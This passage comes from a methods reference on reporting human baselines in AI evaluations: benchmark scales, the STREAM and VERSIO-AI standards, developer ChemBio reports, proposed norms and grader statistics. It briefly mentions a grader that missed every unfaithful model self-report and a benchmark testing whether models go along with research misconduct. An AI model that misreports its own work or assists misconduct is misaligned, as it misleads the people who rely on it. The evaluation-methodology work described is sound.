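| 2.54 | Individual domain experts, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 1.54 | Skilled generalists |
| 0.55 | Average people |

The lab concluded that models had surpassed domain experts on technical and scientific benchmarks in 2025. It projected that they would reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with an interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

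The scale is based on very mixed human scores, with only two to four for most groups. Expert scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, include 81.2% and 69.7%. Skilled generalists scored 21.9% on the same questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the benchmark's creators had kept questions that most non-specialists got wrong. On the MATH benchmark, one computer science student represents skilled generalists and one winner of three Olympiad gold medals represents top performers.

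Two of the committee scores reflect different meanings of "human-level", though they appear on the same scale. The FrontierMath score of 35% is the share of problems that at least one of several teams solved, while the score of 79.6% for a finance benchmark is the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

The lab also left out 8 of 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense that are easy for people and have been hard for AI. With those included, average humans ranked above domain experts. The lab attributes this to missing data, since nobody has given average people the hardest tests. It acknowledges that a single scale doesn't fit both people and models well, because a person who can solve advanced chemistry problems can nearly always answer everyday questions too, while a model that solves them may not.

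A commenter objected that the claims are clearly untrue in some sense, because average people, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests with limited time and scored lower than the leading models. It had already warned that expert-level scores don't mean a model can replace experts at work.

Experts' continued employment is good evidence that models can't yet do everything an expert's job involves at an acceptable cost and with someone accountable for mistakes, but it is weak evidence on whether models answer difficult technical questions better than experts do. It also offers limited reassurance in a risk assessment, because a person who wants help with one dangerous step doesn't need a model that can do the whole job.

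## Norms for reporting a human comparison

Several standards list what researchers should report about an AI test. According to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, reports should give readers enough detail to interpret a result, judge its quality and, where possible, repeat the test. The standards ask for a lot of detail about the people and the model, but less about how researchers scored one against the other or what conclusions the scores support.

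### What existing standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the most detailed rules on human baselines. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit.

| Topic | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| Their scores | An average or other summary | Uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's |
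| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and the time people actually spent |
| No human baseline | The reason | Details that support the reason |
| Substitute for a baseline | Another way to interpret the score | Why the substitute is valid, and its main uncertainties |

A developer may leave out a human baseline if collecting one would be illegal, dangerous or too expensive, or if readers would learn little from it, for example because weaker models already far outscore experts. As an example of a substitute, STREAM describes eight biosecurity experts agreeing on which scores would be worrying. STREAM also accepts some comparisons with other models, but warns that these can hide a dangerous level of ability when all the models improve together.

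For AI graders, STREAM asks whether anyone compared the grader with people or with another grader, and how well they agreed. In its sample wording, three microbiologists' grades had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. That figure is hard to interpret without the correlation among the microbiologists, because the grader did well if theirs was 0.7 but poorly if it was 0.95.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, one of which is human performance. A benchmark gets 15 points for stating a human score and explaining how the researchers obtained it, 10 for the score alone, 5 for mentioning human performance without a figure, and 0 for not mentioning it. The criterion doesn't apply if people can't do the task. Any explained baseline gets full marks, however weak it is, so the 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet, which came from one person,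 would get 15 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting the AI side of the comparison. Its 13 items include the exact model version, the test dates, the tools, the prompts and the number of runs. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the version, whether the paper claims to describe the best available AI or only a certain class of model, and whether reasoning was switched on. They estimate that reporting these takes about two sentences. A separate specification of the checklist instead bases rejection on the version and the test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The date should be one of the essential items, because readers need it to work out which better models existed at the time, but only 18.4% of the full papers they examined gave it.

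*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), written for business researchers, comes closer to what a human-level claim needs. Its checklist includes reporting agreement among people and between people and the model, both with 95% intervals.

### How developers' reports measured up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues sent draft assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment.

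Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were only partly met, and 7 were not met by any report. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but none gave both the human scores and the confidence intervals that readers need to compare the model with experts. Google's report left out the human scores, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's left out the confidence intervals.

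Reed and colleagues compared Gemini's results on six tests with published expert scores. Gemini was ahead on three and possibly within the margin of error on the other three. They note that the virology comparison is flawed because the experts had to pick every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one, which is easier.

The format matters for o3's results. It scored 59% in the easier format and 44% in the harder one, where the experts averaged 22%. Its lead in the harder format was therefore 22 points, but comparing its easier-format score with the experts' harder-format score would inflate that to 37. The easier format also didn't show o3's improvement over OpenAI's earlier o1 model, which scored 59% in that format but 35% in the harder one.

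Two more recent assessments use criteria other than STREAM's, so they don't show whether developers now report human baselines better than they did in spring 2025. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, though some of the missing settings may be in documents that the tools didn't cover. In addition, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares testing at eight companies and records, for example, that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the version it released.

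### Seven norms

The following norms are this reference's own proposals and add to the standards above. They are meant for any paper that says a system performs as well as people, whether or not it uses the phrase "human-level".

1. Name the reading in the sentence that makes the claim. "The grader agrees with individual labelers about as often as they agree with each other" is longer than "the grader is human-level", but nobody will mistake it for a statement about accuracy. Lee and colleagues made a similar change to their conclusion about AI feedback.

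2. Name the panel and the pooling rule in the same place. "The majority of three PhD students" is enough. This stops readers from assuming that the people were experts, or that a pooled score describes a typical person.

3. Score people and the model on the same items, in the same format and against the same reference answer. Otherwise the model can gain an advantage from the scoring alone. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an AI grader agreed with people more closely than they agreed with each other. The paper attributes this to comparing the grader with an average of three ratings and each person with another individual. A leave-one-out comparison would have fixed it. *HumanVQA* adds that people need to be able to zoom in when a question depends on small details.

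4. Fix the measure and the margin before seeing the results, and report intervals. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written situation reports, had a plan that required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name the measure. All four graders passed on the agreement rate, and only one passed on kappa. The scoring code, written before the labeling, used the agreement rate, so there is no sign that the researchers picked the easier measure afterwards. But a plan that leaves the measure open allows exactly that.

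5. Report agreement with individuals, agreement with the panel, and accuracy on a subset whose answers someone has checked independently. This catches a grader that repeats people's shared errors, as the popular-answer grader did in the worked case.

6. Report separately the items that people get wrong and the errors that cost most. A high overall rate can hide complete failure on both. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an AI grader checked whether models had described their own work faithfully. It agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses, but it had called every response faithful and missed all three inaccurate ones. Its kappa was 0.

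7. State the model version, its settings and the date of the test. This prevents readers from applying the result to a different system. It covers the grader as well as the model under test.

Meeting the norm on costly errors usually requires deliberately searching for them. Three inaccurate responses are too few to measure how many a grader catches, since a grader that catches 60% of them would still miss all three 6% of the time. Researchers can include extra examples of the rare kind of response, as long as they report results for each kind separately or weight the results by how common each kind really is. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, had three people label 200 responses for each of five ways of phrasing the request. An overall figure would have hidden that agreement was lowest for covert requests, both among the people and between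 them and the AI graders.

Researchers should also check the labels that the claim uses. Suppose a final label depends on four separate decisions by the grader, each right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. For this reason, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checks the final labels behind its headline figures instead of the individual decisions. Its raters are four people and two AI models. The paper reports agreement for each group and for all six together, which matters because AI raters may share the grader's mistakes.

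### Which conclusion each reading supports

| Safety conclusion | Labeler reading | Panel reading | Outcome reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader can replace one labeler | Yes, if the others stay | Yes, if the others stay | Yes, if labels are meant to be correct rather than to record opinions |
| The grader can replace the panel | No | Yes, if the panel's own errors are acceptable | Yes, if it is at least as accurate as the panel's pooled judgment |
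| The grader can work unsupervised | No | No | Yes, if costly errors are rare enough on the items it will see in use |
| The model is above or below a danger threshold | No | Only if the threshold is defined by expert judgment | Yes, if the test measures the result the threshold names |

Every "yes" also depends on a large enough sample and a margin that suits the purpose. If a grader is meant to replace a panel, matching the pooled judgment as often as one labeler does is a weak standard. Matching it as often as a second panel would is a stricter standard, but even the perfect grader in the worked case failed it. Accuracy on the checked subset avoids both problems.

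### Three claims rewritten

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* describes a grader's agreement with an expert on one category, a kappa of 0.52, as "similar" to the 0.54 between two experts. This is a fair labeler reading, but the first figure comes from 320 responses and the second from 100 of them. A kappa of about 0.5 on 100 items has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 in either direction. Under the norms, the claim could read:

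> On this category, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with one expert about as closely as a second expert did (kappa 0.52 on 320 responses, compared with 0.54 on 100 of them). The sample is too small to rule out that the model's kappa is lower than the second expert's by 0.1.

The researchers could improve the comparison without collecting new data by computing all three kappas on the 100 responses that the grader and both experts all labeled.

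*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on clinical questions that standard guidelines don't cover. It reports that experts agreed with its AI grader between 85.6% and 96.9% of the time (95% interval), and that this "surpasses the agreement levels in MT-Bench", where two people agreed about 81% of the time. But the MT-Bench labelers chose the better of two chatbot answers, often with little to separate them. Their agreement can't serve as a human baseline for grading clinical answers, on which two doctors might agree 80% of the time or 99%. A version that needs no further data is:

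> Experts agreed with the grader's verdicts on these clinical answers 86% to 97% of the time (95% interval). This does not show whether the grader agrees with experts as often as another expert would.

The last example concerns a danger threshold. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, reported in 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 did well on its written tests, "exceeding all expert human scores". It called the results on tasks that the model had to carry out as an agent strong but less conclusive. SecureBio gave the test dates and said that the biological content filter was off, both of which readers need. However, "all expert human scores" could refer to the experts' average on each test or to every individual expert, and a reader could take either as evidence that the model has crossed a threshold. With N and T standing for the missing details, a rewritten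 claim might be:

> On SecureBio's written biology tests, pre-release GPT-5.5 scored higher than the best of N experts, who had T hours. SecureBio tested two versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with biological content filtering off. The tests measure knowledge and don't show how much the model would help a novice.

If the model beat only the average expert, "the average of N experts" would have to replace "the best of N experts". The last sentence matters most for OpenAI's novice threshold.

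Some researchers already limit their claims this way. Harfi and colleagues claim only that their grader is good enough to compare overall pass rates, not that it is "interchangeable with humans". They also disclose that excluding one crowd worker under a predetermined rule raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.50. Even the narrower claim holds only if the grader makes similar errors on each model, and they acknowledge having too few labels to measure agreement for each model separately.

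### The cost of human checks

Most of the norms take only a few sentences to follow. Collecting human labels and checking answers take more work, but a small study can reduce both by choosing carefully which answers to check.

If a grader and a labeler give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so comparing their accuracy requires checking only the items on which they disagree.

Suppose the chatbot company has one person label 300 randomly chosen replies, and the grader disagrees on 30. Pharmacists or other specialists check those 30 and find that the grader was right on 12 and the labeler on 18. The grader's accuracy is lower by

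(18 − 12) / 300 = 2 percentage points,

with a 95% interval from about 5.6 points lower to 1.6 points higher. The grader would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points and narrowly fail one with a margin of 5. If the specialists had instead checked 50 of the 300 replies at random, the margin of error would have been about 9 points in either direction instead of 3.6.

The disagreements show which of the two is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. Any errors they share are among the 270 replies they agree on, so the company also has to check a random sample of those. Twenty is a reasonable minimum, which brings the total to 50 checks. Even if the specialists found no errors in the 20, up to about 14% of the agreed replies could still be wrong. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a grader that ranks drafts, but it is far too great for one that decides alone which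 medical advice reaches users.

A cheap minimum version therefore consists of:

- one sentence that gives the reading, the people, the pooling rule and the margin
- one sentence that gives the model version, its settings and the test date
- human labels on about 300 random items
- independent checks of every disagreement and of at least 20 agreements
- separate counts of the most costly errors, even if there are only a few.

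A study with a single labeler can't show that a grader agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. That would require a second person to label at least some of the same items. Otherwise, the claim would be that the grader is about as accurate as this labeler, which is often more useful.

### When nobody can supply a reference answer

Some answers are too long or difficult for anyone to check, and more will be as models improve. This can make the norm on checked answers seem impossible to meet.

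Researchers can sometimes find a substitute that doesn't depend on knowing the answer to every item. They can wait for a forecast to come true or have software test a program. They can also create items with known answers, as Zubeldia and colleagues did when they planted errors in scientific papers. A reviewer that finds planted errors won't necessarily find natural ones, which may be subtler, so researchers should state in their claim that the errors were planted.

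If there is no substitute, the claim has to be limited to what the labelers or panel judged. For example, a paper could report that philosophers rated a model's arguments as highly as those of graduate students. That result describes what the philosophers think of the arguments, which may be all the researchers wanted to know. It would not support relying on the model to settle a question that the philosophers couldn't.

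A panel of experts can decide which scores should cause concern, as in STREAM's example. The experts may be wrong about how test scores translate into real harm, but a threshold they set before seeing the results is still better than a judgment the developer makes after learning its model's score.

### Measuring people and AI together

Two position papers object to treating evaluation as a contest between AI and people. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should put more weight on how well people and AI perform together. They argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so tests that reward AI for beating people push developers to build AI that replaces people. Such tests also give little credit for asking useful questions, expressing uncertainty or helping a person learn.

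The system that is most accurate on its own isn't always the best partner for a human reviewer. Suppose one grader is right on 90% of replies, and its errors are obvious enough for the reviewer to catch 80% of them. Another is right on 95%, but its errors are convincing and the reviewer catches only 20%. If the reviewer never overturns a correct verdict, 98% of the final verdicts are right with the first grader and 96% with the second. A company that plans to keep its reviewers should test them with each grader before choosing one.

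Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping solo tests for quick screening, using simulated people to develop collaborative systems, and using real participants for systems close to deployment. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show less fatigue, bias and variety than real ones. For a first study, they suggest giving software developers real programming problems and comparing four arrangements: a person alone, AI alone, and two ways of working together.

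Two of those arrangements make up an ordinary human comparison, so the norms still apply. Solo results are also still needed when a company wants to remove people from a task. But the argument is strong for misuse risks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of whether AI helps someone make a weapon already test a person and an AI together, and that testing only the AI could greatly underestimate the danger.

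### Designing tests for AI

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) object to giving AI systems tests made for people and interpreting the scores as measures of human traits such as intelligence or personality. The designers of a psychological test choose its questions and scoring by studying how a particular human population answers. A language model's score on that test may not measure the same thing.

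The technical requirement is called measurement invariance. If X stands for the answers to a test, ξ for the trait it measures and g for a group of test takers, then for every level y of the trait,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of answers. In other words, test takers with the same level of the trait should have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If this fails for people and language models, equal scores need not mean equal levels of the trait.

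A model can get a typical human score on a personality test by giving the same answer to every question. These tests often ask for answers from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring on some questions, so that a 4 counts as a 2. If half the questions for a trait are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything averages 3. That score looks typical because human averages on one widely used test range from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait.

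This is a good reason to reject a claim that a model has human-level intelligence because it matched people's scores on an IQ test. It is a weaker objection to claims about a specific task. If a model grader catches 80 of 100 harmful replies and a human labeler catches 75, the two numbers measure the same thing, however each reached its answers. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing scores on human tests can give valuable insights into what models can do. They also list four open problems that researchers must solve before they can design AI-specific tests in a principled way, so such tests are not yet ready to replace human ones.

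A model that matches a human score on a test may lack other abilities that people with that score usually have. For example, a doctor who passes a medical exam can usually notice when a patient has misunderstood a question, even though the exam doesn't measure this. A claim should therefore name the task the researchers tested, such as "marking chatbot replies as harmful", instead of a broader trait such as "moral judgment" or "medical expertise".
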